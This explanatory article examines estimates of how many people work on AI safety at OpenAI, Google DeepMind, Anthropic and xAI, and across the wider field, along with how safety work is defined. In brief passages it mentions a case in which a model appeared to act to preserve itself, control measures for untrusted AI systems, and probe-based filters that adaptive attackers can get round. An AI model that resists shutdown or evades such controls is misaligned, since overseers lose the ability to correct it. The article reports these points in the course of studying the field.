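# The estimate that a few hundred people work on AI safety at the major developers

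## The claim and the figure of 373

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People do this work in universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies, as well as at the companies that build the most capable systems. The number of safety staff at those companies matters to debates over AI policy because staffing looks like a rough measure of how seriously a developer takes the risks of its own products. Parmy Olson (2026) offered an estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published on 18 March 2026. The figure that circulates from the column is about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

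The four companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, which makes Grok. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, places all of them among the "leading foundation labs". All four train large AI models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, images and code, and sell access to them. People use these products as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that write software or operate a computer with little supervision. The list leaves out other large developers, including Meta, Amazon and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

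Such companies use the word "safety" for two kinds of work. In safety research, people study how AI systems can fail or be misaligned (pursue aims their developers did not intend) and try to develop methods to prevent this. In product safety, they work to keep released models from causing harm now by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and enforcing the usage rules.

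### What Olson wrote

Olson is a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion. She previously reported for the Wall Street Journal and Forbes. Her book *Supremacy*, about the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind, won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award. A syndicated copy of her February 2026 column about Anthropic carries the usual notice that it reflects the author's personal views.

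The March column opens by saying that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large wide-body airliner seats between 300 and 500 passengers, so 373 people would fit on one. Olson hedges the claim more than most people who repeat it, writing that the number "appears" to be this small, that the people "might" fit, and that the comparison rests on "a rough estimate of how these companies are staffed".

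She opens with present harms, writing that the technology makes errors, is largely untested in the wild, and has had toxic side effects on mental health. Most of these are matters of product safety. Her opening gives no reason to think that the 373 people work on existential risk, the risk that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, though readers who come to the figure from the literature on that risk may assume they do.

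### The numbers and the division

The figures appear in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a news-curation site's summary of the column. Mentat puts the combined workforce of the four companies at more than 11,000 and writes that Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on making the systems safe. The count is therefore second-hand and approximate.

Dividing 373 by 11,000 gives 0.0339, which rounds to the stated 3.4%, or about one employee in 29. A share rounds to 3.4% only if the total is between about 10,810 and 11,130, so "more than 11,000" must mean only slightly more, unless someone calculated the percentage from 11,000 itself.

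That total looks a bit low. The Information's *Google DeepMind*, an organisation chart dated March 2025, shows Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, overseeing around 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), which also circulated as *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, appeared six weeks before the flight column. It described OpenAI's workforce as double the size of Anthropic's, which makes about 4,000. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), published five days after the flight column, gives approximately 4,500 for OpenAI and 1,500 for Anthropic. Either pair adds up to 6,000. Adding Google DeepMind brings the sum to 11,600, excluding xAI, and 373 is 3.2% of that. Using the higher figure for both OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the share to 3.1%, and including xAI's staff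 would lower it a little further.

Olson may have used a smaller number for Google DeepMind, or numbers from different dates. These companies grow so quickly that a few months can explain a gap of several hundred people. The discrepancy changes the share by a few tenths of a percentage point, which is too little to matter for anyone's view of AI safety staffing.

Counting Google DeepMind as a separate company matters far more. It is a division of Google, which has 183,000 staff according to Olson's February column. If the total included all of them, 373 people would be about 0.2% of it. The narrower total is more sensible because most Google employees have nothing to do with building AI models. But Google also employs people outside Google DeepMind who deal with abuse of its products, and a count of safety staff limited to the division would miss them even if their work covers Gemini.

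### How the count was made

Nobody outside Bloomberg seems to know how Olson arrived at 373. Mentat lists the counting method as undisclosed. It also objects that the count doesn't define "safety", which could cover several different jobs: alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy.

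A journalist could estimate such a number in several ways, each with its own source of error. Searching staff profiles on a site like LinkedIn finds people with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles, but misses the many at AI companies whose titles say only "research scientist" or "member of technical staff". Asking the companies for a figure means accepting each company's own definition of safety, and a press office has an incentive to prefer a broad one. Interviews with current and former employees can correct for this, but people in a company of several thousand tend to have a poor idea of the size of any team but their own.

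The figure of 373 may have come from a list of names or a sum of team sizes, since someone guessing would more likely say 350 or 400. Even if it did, that doesn't show which job titles were included, and the estimate depends on that choice.

Mentat contrasts a safety team of two or three people at xAI with roughly 200 at OpenAI to show that companies vary widely around the 3.4% average. These two numbers can't be treated as part of a breakdown of the 373 by company, so subtracting them doesn't give a reliable count of the safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would come to about 170. Press reports attribute the OpenAI figure to court testimony in May 2026, two months after the column, and nothing ties either number to Olson's own tally. The witness may well have counted a different set of jobs.

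None of the four companies appears to publish an audited count of its safety staff, so the safety count can't be checked as the total workforce can. Anyone can compare the total with press reports or with Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes a database of staff numbers that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The safety figure is therefore only reliable enough to support "a few hundred". If the tally were off by 100 people in either direction, the share could be as low as 2.5% or as high as 4.3%, and "a few hundred" would still be true.

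### Headcount, full-time equivalents and share

Headcount is the number of people employed, with each person counted as one regardless of how much of their time goes to the work being measured. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the labour of one person working full time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE. Some estimates of the AI safety workforce use headcount and others use FTEs, and people often compare them as if the units were the same.

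Olson's figure is a headcount of the 373 people Mentat describes as working "full-time" on safety. This could mean people with full-time contracts who hold safety jobs, or people who spend all of their working hours on safety. The second reading excludes everyone who does safety work alongside something else. Suppose 200 engineers across the four companies each spend one day a week testing whether a new model behaves badly. Together they would supply 40 full-time equivalents of safety work, but under that reading none of them would be among the 373. The amount of such work is unknown, but it is unlikely to be negligible at companies where the people who train a model also decide how it should behave.

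A headcount can also overstate the amount of safety work. Someone with a safety title may spend much of the week on tasks that mainly make the product more useful, but still be counted as working full-time on safety.

Whether enough people are studying a given problem depends on their number, not their share of the staff. The share is some indication of a company's priorities, but every kind of hiring affects it. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, with the new people going into product development, engineering, research and sales. If those 3,500 people joined the 11,000 at the four companies and nothing else changed, the share of safety staff would fall from 3.4% to 2.6%. Keeping it at 3.4% would take about 120 new safety hires.

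Much of this growth is commercial. Epoch AI found that sales and sales-related hiring rose sharply at both Anthropic and OpenAI over a year. When a company is building up a sales force, a fall in the share of its staff working on safety is weak evidence that it has turned away from safety. It is somewhat better evidence that safety work has not kept up with the company's number of customers, which might be worrying for other reasons.

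The 3.4% share also cannot establish Olson's claim that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" beside the money that goes into making the systems more powerful. The share measures headcount rather than spending, and it counts safety staff against everyone on the payroll, including lawyers and accountants. Testing her claim would require at least the number of people who do capabilities work, meaning work to make AI systems more able. If that were half of the 11,000, a proportion chosen only for illustration, there would be about 15 of them for every safety employee, whereas misreading the 3.4% as a comparison of safety and capabilities staff would suggest 28. The gap in spending could easily be wider than either ratio, since training a large model requires expensive computing hardware as well as salaries, so Olson may still be right about the imbalance.

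### How the claim changed in retelling

By 23 March, Intelligibberish was applying the claim about the four companies to the whole AI industry. Its article asks readers to imagine putting everyone in the industry whose job is to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm on a plane, and says, "They'd all fit. Easily." The article attributes this conclusion to Olson. Its headline goes further, putting "every AI safety researcher" on the plane.

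This version drops Olson's "might". It covers everybody in the field instead of the staff of four companies, but only those working to prevent catastrophe instead of on safety in general. It also describes them all as researchers, although a tally of safety roles could include people who review abuse reports or write policy. Including more organizations should raise the number and including fewer kinds of work should lower it, so there is no reason to expect the same planeload comparison to fit.

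The headline is wrong as a statement about the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field at about 1,100 FTEs, including about 600 in technical work, and the technical group alone would not fit on any airliner on the Atlantic route. The rest of the Intelligibberish article relies on events at single companies, such as OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to disband a seven-person Mission Alignment team and move its members to other jobs. Those events may reflect OpenAI's priorities but have no bearing on the size of the total.

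Olson bears a little of the responsibility for the drift. Her sentence about the flight mentions no companies, only "the number of people focused on making sure it's safe", and she doesn't discuss how "these companies" are staffed until a few lines later. A reader who stopped after the flight sentence would think the figure covered the whole industry.

A similar phrase was already circulating about the people who build AI systems. In February 2026 a column in HeraldNet quoted a viral post by Matt Shumer, the chief executive of two small technology companies, who wrote that "a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies" were shaping the future. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who half remembers both claims could easily merge them. The claims also conflict if taken literally, because if only a few hundred researchers drive the technology forward, 373 safety staff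 would roughly match them in number and would not be a negligible share. Shumer's phrase reads as a figure of speech, though, so it would be a poor basis for calculating the proportion of staff who work on safety.

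## Earlier counts of the whole field

Years before Olson's column, people concerned about severe risks from AI used "a few hundred" to mean everyone in the world who worked on those risks, whether at a company, a university or a charity. Only a minority of those people worked for AI developers. Olson's 373 covers different employers and probably different jobs, so it is not an update of the older figure, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

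The first estimates were rough. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, a presentation put it below 100 in 2021, and three estimates from 2022 fell between 100 and 200. Interest in the number came largely from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where their time and money will do the most good. They consider how neglected a problem is because one more person is likely to make a bigger difference where few people already work on it. The difference between 200 and 400 people hardly affects that judgment, so nobody had much reason to count carefully.

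### The counts of 2022 and 2023

Stephen McAleese made a more careful attempt in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, posted in September 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded problems like biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted anyone doing that work as a researcher, and gave his figures in full-time equivalents. He listed organisations and estimated the number of researchers at each, preferably from a staff page. When that wasn't enough, he asked people who worked there, counted the people who had written safety publications, or used LinkedIn's figures.

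This gave him 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. His ranges were wide, from 99 to 558 for the technical group and from 41 to 203 for the other. The bottom of each range is roughly the total of the low estimates for all the organisations, and the top is roughly the total of the high ones. That overstates the uncertainty, since he is unlikely to have guessed too high everywhere at once. But the largest row in his technical table was a catch-all of 80 people, mostly independent researchers and students he had found through the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and a list like that is easy to get wrong.

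The companies made up a small part of the total. McAleese estimated that DeepMind had 20 technical researchers, OpenAI 20 and Anthropic 15, together about a fifth of the technical group. He had low confidence in the Anthropic figure, which he thought could be anywhere from 5 to 40. He also estimated that OpenAI and DeepMind had 10 governance researchers each, after raising the OpenAI figure from 5 when a commenter told him there were more.

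80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling pressing global problems, had its own estimate of 300. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised it to about 400 full-time equivalents, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Around three quarters of them did technical research. Hilton attributed the increase to a better estimate, not to growth in the field.

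He reached the figure by combining three others. For technical work, AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, gave him a mean of 196. A method he adapted from Gavin Leech, which also credits relevant work by academics, gave 580. McAleese's list, after some re-sorting, gave 267. Hilton then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

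The same calculation for governance and strategy, with means of 151, 100 and 81, gives about 107. This brings the total to roughly 420. An ordinary average would have given a total of about 460, because the high figure from Leech's method would have raised it more.

The three inputs are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same organisations and one of them is McAleese's count. Hilton spent about two days on the exercise and thought more work was unlikely to change anyone's decisions. The figures of 196 and 580 are both for the same field at about the same time, and much of the difference probably comes from how each method treats academics who don't belong to an AI safety organisation.

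Hilton also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as operations management. He based this on the ratio of researchers to other staff in AI Watch, and his 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the 800 is close to a guess. Still, including people who support the research can triple a count. A count of company staff similarly depends on whether it includes recruiters and project managers on safety teams.

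By this time at least one publication had already presented the worldwide figure as a company figure. The State of AI Report (2021), an annual survey by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, counted fewer than 100 researchers working on long-term alignment at seven leading organisations, some of them academic, and left out safety work on nearer-term problems. (At Anthropic, founded that year, long-term alignment researchers made up 42% of the staff.) A slide in the State of AI Report (2022) put the number of researchers working full-time on AI safety at 300, without limiting it to any set of employers. But the launch announcement for that report (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) placed all 300 "at large AI labs" and compared them with the previous year's figure of under 100.

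This is hard to believe. Two weeks earlier, McAleese had found 55 technical researchers at the three best-known companies, and the usual estimate for the entire field was 300. The apparent tripling in a year probably came mostly from comparing a figure for seven organisations with one for the whole world. Intelligibberish later made the opposite mistake with Olson's figure.

### How McAleese made the 2025 count

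McAleese repeated the exercise in 2025, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the source of the total of about 1,100 FTEs. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page on its website, LinkedIn, and its published research and the names on it. Each estimate was "an intuitive guess based on this information", and this time he gave no ranges. The guesses added up to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

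McAleese's totals differ slightly between his text and his tables, though by far less than the uncertainty in the guesses behind them. In the text he gives 629 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, 604 of them at organisations that were still active. The rows of the technical table also add up to 629, and three of the listed groups, with 25 FTEs between them, had closed, which accounts for the 604. The total printed under that table is 645, which looks like a leftover from an earlier version, perhaps from before he deleted a duplicate entry for Apart Research that a reader had noticed. For non-technical work he gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations in the text and 489 at 45 in the table.

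Comparing the total with the one from 2022 is riskier, because McAleese used broader criteria the second time. His technical list now includes AI security firms, and he described it as covering misuse as well as misalignment. The non-technical list includes the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, with 50 FTEs, and the campaign group Pause AI, with 20. The rise from 363 to 1,100 comes partly from hiring and partly from a longer list of organizations, and nobody has separated the two.

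McAleese's growth rates don't settle the question either. Going from 277 technical researchers to 604 in three years means growing about 30% a year, but his fitted curve gives 21%. To draw the curve, he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010. When a commenter objected that the resulting figure of about 50 for 2015 was too high, he agreed. The 21% is probably too low, because inflating the early years flattens the curve, and the 30% is probably too high, because the later count used a longer list.

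### The company rows

McAleese's figures for the companies in both years were as follows.

| Company | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Governance, 2022 | Governance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 | no row | no row |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | no row | 5 | no row | no row |

xAI doesn't appear in any of the tables. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together had 85 technical and 20 governance FTEs in 2025. That makes 105, compared with the 373 that Olson counted at the same three companies and xAI about six months later.

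The governance figures are the least reliable. They are the same as in 2022, when McAleese rated his confidence in them as low and gave a range of 1 to 20 for each company, so he may have carried them over. One commenter pointed out that other developers, including Anthropic, also had safety or governance teams. McAleese said he would add more companies, but the published table still has no governance row for Anthropic.

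If the rows are roughly right, about 1,000 of the 1,100 FTEs were outside the big developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had 50 technical FTEs, more than any company on the list, and another 25 in governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had 40. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had 31, and Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for looking inside models, had 29. Most of the other entries were university groups and non-profits with fewer than 20 people each.

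On these figures, the companies' share of the technical field fell from a fifth to about a seventh between the two counts. The fall could be real, since several of the larger outside groups, including the UK institute, were founded only in 2023 or 2024. It could equally come from a counting method that works well for small organisations but badly for large ones.

There is good reason to doubt the method when it is applied to large companies. At a non-profit with 15 people, the team page lists nearly everyone, and nearly everyone works on safety. Companies with thousands of staff have no such page, so McAleese worked from research agendas and publications instead, and counted only teams that were "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model). An outsider can identify such a team from its papers, but can't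 tell how much time engineers elsewhere in the company spend on safety.

The count therefore excluded people who spend only part of their time on safety work. McAleese said, for example, that he would not have counted someone who splits their time between ordinary benchmark testing and new alignment methods. He acknowledged that there could be many such staff and that they might add significantly to the real amount of safety work at a company. Leaving them out doesn't fit well with a count in FTEs, and his company rows are closer to the headcount of a few dedicated teams. The rows also omit people whose safety work never leads to a paper, such as those who build filters or watch for misuse.

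### Objections to the count

Several readers doubted the company figures. One was surprised to see so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that, as far as he knew, each had a few teams of the kind he was counting, but that his figures could be too low because both companies had been growing rapidly. Another believed Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Nobody in either exchange gave a source that an outsider could check.

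A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, argued that the post measured how many people work at AI safety organisations, which is well below the number who work on AI safety. He said many academics do relevant research in departments that don't use the label. He accepted that the post also overcounted somewhat, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but he expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number working on AI safety.

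The same researcher could check one row from first-hand knowledge. McAleese had estimated 10 technical FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the researcher put the true figure at about 18. The estimate was about 44% too low even though the center has a public list of members. The estimates for large companies, which publish no such list, are probably no more accurate.

He also complained that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The published table lists one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as he could and asked for names to add. The omission doesn't affect the companies Olson counted, but it means the 1,100 should not be read as a worldwide total.

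Other errors made the count too high. McAleese had entered 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. A commenter who worked there said that it covers a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of the work dealt with the governance of transformative AI, which would make about 6 FTEs. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated and offered to lower the figure. The commenter expected the same problem at other broad institutes on the list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, so the non-technical total could be a fair bit too high as a count of people working on severe risks.

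In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised his estimate for that year to more than 100. A commenter noticed that his revisions of past years always went up, and suggested that each time he updates the list, he discovers people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, he must be missing a similar group today. The commenter calculated from the earlier revisions that the true number was probably 50 to 100% higher than the current estimate.

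McAleese attributed the revisions to including more organisations and changing the model for past years. In the old model an organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while in the new one it starts at full size. This change weakens the objection, because it raises the figure for 2016 even if he discovered nobody new. But citing the added organisations comes close to conceding the objection, since the commenter had described exactly this kind of late discovery. For example, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which McAleese dates to 2018, has 20 FTEs in his 2025 list, and Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dated to 2020, has 10, but neither had a row in 2022. The technical count is probably too low, though the size of the correction is much less certain than "50 to 100%" implies.

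### Estimates since then

80,000 Hours now gives a much higher number than either of McAleese's totals. It has replaced the article that carried Hilton's estimate, as Qureshi explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025). The current profile, *Loss of control* (revised 2026), quotes the figure of 1,100 and says it may be an undercount because it only includes organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. The profile's own estimate is "a few thousand people working on major AI risks". It gives no list of organisations, interval or method, so readers cannot check the estimate as they can check McAleese's rows.

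The scope is also wider, as 80,000 Hours notes that not all of these people focus on AI systems that seek power. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives the same "few thousand" and lists risks that include small groups using AI to seize power and people using it to make biological weapons. An expert on biological weapons who studies what AI adds to the threat could belong in this total, but might well not work at any organisation on McAleese's list.

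80,000 Hours compares its estimate with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets everyone on the payroll of those two bodies, including accountants and fundraisers, against people working on AI risk. Hilton's estimate of complementary roles suggests support staff can outnumber the people doing direct work. Still, there are many other environmental and public health organisations, so a stricter comparison would hardly reverse the conclusion.

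Nobody appears to have published a new organisation-by-organisation count of the field in 2026. McAleese's total of 1,100 can be adjusted to reach the newer estimate, but only just. The commenter's correction of 50 to 100% raises it to between 1,650 and 2,200, and another year of growth at 21 to 30% gives roughly 2,000 to 2,900. This applies the correction to the non-technical half of the field too, where McAleese may have counted too many people, judging by the broad institutes. A total below 2,000 is therefore quite possible on a strict definition, but "a few hundred" is no longer defensible for the whole field.

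## Which jobs count as safety work

At least eight kinds of work at an AI developer could be called safety work, and Olson's figure of 373 might include any of them. Google and Anthropic describe their teams in enough detail to show what most of these jobs involve.

### Eight kinds of work

Alignment researchers study what makes models misaligned and how to prevent it through training. The main group at Google DeepMind is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a July job advert, gives the team's aim as reducing existential and catastrophic risk. Some of its members work on debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning and a human judge decides between them. They hope this would let people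 supervise a system more knowledgeable than themselves.

Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model, and Anthropic lists a team of them on its *Research* page. At Google DeepMind, such researchers also investigate suspicious model behaviour, work they call model forensics. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that ambiguous instructions explained one case in which a model appeared to be preserving itself.

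People who test for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, help someone design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Google's policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets thresholds for such abilities. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), an account of how the company governs its AI, staff tested Gemini 3 against these thresholds before its release.

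Other engineers build misuse safeguards, the filters and monitors that stop people from using a model to do harm. Anthropic's Safeguards team, judging by its name, does this work.

Developers also need people to write the rules for a model's behaviour and train the model to follow them. Google's content policies for Gemini cover topics including child safety, sexual content and medical information. Google has advertised for a *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* to design this kind of training for agents, which plan and act over many steps.

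Trust and safety staff deal with what users do after a product is released. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse. A reviewer might read an account's flagged activity and decide whether to close the account.

Security engineers protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how much security the company expects at each level of dangerous capability.

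Policy and governance staff write frameworks of this sort, organise reviews before a release and deal with governments. Google DeepMind's undated advert *AGI Safety Manager* is for one such job, in its Responsible Development & Innovation team. Google's AGI Futures Council is also involved in governance, advising on long-term risks, but its members are senior managers and directors of the parent company and would not normally count as safety staff.

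A few teams are hard to place on this list. Anthropic's Economic Research team studies how AI affects work and productivity, and the company's page lists it beside Alignment. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which examines how people use AI, works closely with Policy and Safeguards and could reasonably be grouped with either.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

The narrow definition counts only teams whose stated aim is to reduce severe or existential risk from advanced AI through technical research. The middle definition adds people who test for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards against misuse, or shape model behaviour through training and written rules. The broad definition also includes people who work on trust and safety operations, the security of model weights, or policy and governance.

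| Kind of work | Example | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretability | Interpretability team, Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Frontier Red Team, Anthropic | no | yes | yes |
| Misuse safeguards | Safeguards team, Anthropic | no | yes | yes |
| Training and written rules | Gemini Safety, Google DeepMind | no | yes | yes |
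| Trust and safety enforcement | Trust & Safety, Google | no | no | yes |
| Security of model weights | Security teams, Google | no | no | yes |
| Policy and governance | Responsible Development & Innovation, Google DeepMind | no | no | yes |

The narrow column is less precise than it looks because it counts people by team. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team also builds dangerous-capability tests and advises executives, and the people who do this work are counted with the rest of the team. Anthropic's description of its Interpretability team mentions AI safety but not severe risk, so a very strict count could exclude that team. That would be odd, since McAleese's count of the field explicitly included interpretability.

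The best reason for the narrow definition is that it isolates work a company might have no commercial reason to do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) considered how each type of safety research helps a developer's reputation, its ability to meet regulations and the usefulness of its products. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power scores poorly on all three. Few customers notice it, regulators would struggle to write a rule about it, and a system that pursues its goals less persistently may be worth less. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected: deliberately building misaligned models to study them, the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and new designs meant to be safe from the outset. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly concludes that business incentives increasingly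 shape what the leading companies study.

However, developers' incentives change. Delaney and colleagues found no papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI up to July 2024 on controlling AI systems that the developer can't trust. Google DeepMind has since published a roadmap for doing this, and Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect the team's control measures to become "load-bearing for safety in the near future". A company that runs AI agents on its own computers has selfish reasons to want such measures. A team's stated aim is therefore only a rough guide to whether the market would have paid for its work anyway.

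People inside the companies use the narrow definition too. In a footnote to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He counted only the team motivated specifically by AGI safety. He left out AI governance, and he also left out teams working on robustness and on better use of human feedback, though he called their research "clearly relevant". He was trying to compare like with like, so the footnote shouldn't be read as a claim that the other teams don't do safety work.

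The argument for the middle definition is that it counts the work that protects people from a model in use. If testers find that a model can help with cyberattacks, somebody has to train it to refuse and somebody else has to catch the requests that get through. A narrow count can miss most of these people. When Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of the relevant work. Shah and Farquhar write that by 2026 it was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". A count limited to the original team could have shown no growth while the work expanded. The drawback of the middle definition is that it puts people who worry about human extinction in the same total as people who keep a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

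The broad definition follows what companies themselves may call safety. Google's report presents research, policies, testing, mitigation, launch reviews, enforcement and governance forums as layers of a single system, and the head of Trust & Safety wrote the foreword. A press office that wanted a broad count could cite this report to justify including staff from all of these areas. Some academics use an equally broad definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of AI safety as any endeavour dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems. Under that definition, closing abusive accounts is safety work just as alignment research is.

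The companies' own descriptions of their work set no obvious limit on which jobs to count as safety. The foreword to Google's report extends "responsibility" to giving people broad access to useful AI, and mentions flood forecasting. That work may be admirable, but a count of safety jobs that included it would end up including most of the company.

### Research that ends up in the product

Even with these definitions, it can be hard to say whether a given person does research or product safety. Two years ago, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Shah and Farquhar report that the method gave mainly negative results on practical tasks, so the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Some members took up probes, which now help guard the public versions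 of Gemini.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. As Gemini processes a prompt, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on these numbers from a middle layer to tell requests for help with cyberattacks from harmless ones. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of simply answering. Gemini computes these numbers anyway, so the check adds very little computation. Having a second language model of similar ability read every prompt could double the computation.

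The main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long prompts, where an attack may take up only a few lines and averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens instead. They also tried passing cases where a probe's score was inconclusive to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. It did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

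This is safety research by any ordinary standard, and also a filter on a commercial product. The researchers count under the narrow definition because their team exists to reduce existential risk. Shah and Farquhar say the team "helped implement" the safeguards and that adding probes affected many parts of Google's infrastructure. Engineers from other teams must therefore have worked on the filter too, but they count only under the middle definition.

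Alignment research at Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. The team used to avoid working on Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now has an area called Deep Alignment, whose members work closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into the released model. Shah and Farquhar say the team changed because today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over. They add that choices made now may affect how later systems turn out, and that if Gemini models will soon do AI research themselves, those particular models need to be aligned.

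Product work also overlaps with research. In its advert for the Gemini Safety job, Google asks for someone who will bring the AGI Safety team's alignment research into practical training and "own the path from research to production". Under the definitions above, this person falls in the middle group and a Deep Alignment researcher in the narrow one, although the two might spend much of the week in the same meetings.

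Counting by team gives a definite number, but a team's work can change. Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing fraction of its effort putting its research into practice. Its members could do much more product safety work next year without changing jobs, and a narrow headcount would stay the same.

### Safety work that also sells

The line between safety and capabilities work is no clearer. One example is the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. After its first stage of training, a language model only predicts how a text will continue, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers change this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make answers that people would rate as helpful more likely.

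Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. A system that does what people ask, and understands what they mean, is to that extent aligned. It is also a much better product, because customers will pay for a model that summarises a contract when asked and doesn't insult anyone. Delaney and colleagues concluded that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research". Of the 80 company safety papers they examined, the largest group was about improving human feedback.

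The two purposes sometimes diverge. A user may want help with something harmful, or may give a high rating to an answer that is pleasant but false. In other cases people can't tell whether an answer is good, because the model knows more than they do. Debate is meant to address that last problem, and it belongs to the same branch of research as RLHF. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the parts of this branch that are ready to use over speculative ones like debate, because the benefits would be more likely and come sooner.

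The middle definition includes the training that shapes model behaviour. Taken literally, that could cover everyone who works on a model after its first stage of training, including people who teach it to write better code. A sensible count would include only people whose assigned task is to prevent harm, though it would still depend on how managers describe the task.

### The safetywashing argument

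If the same work can improve both safety and sales, a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for this practice and examine how far common safety benchmarks make it possible. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to score their models.

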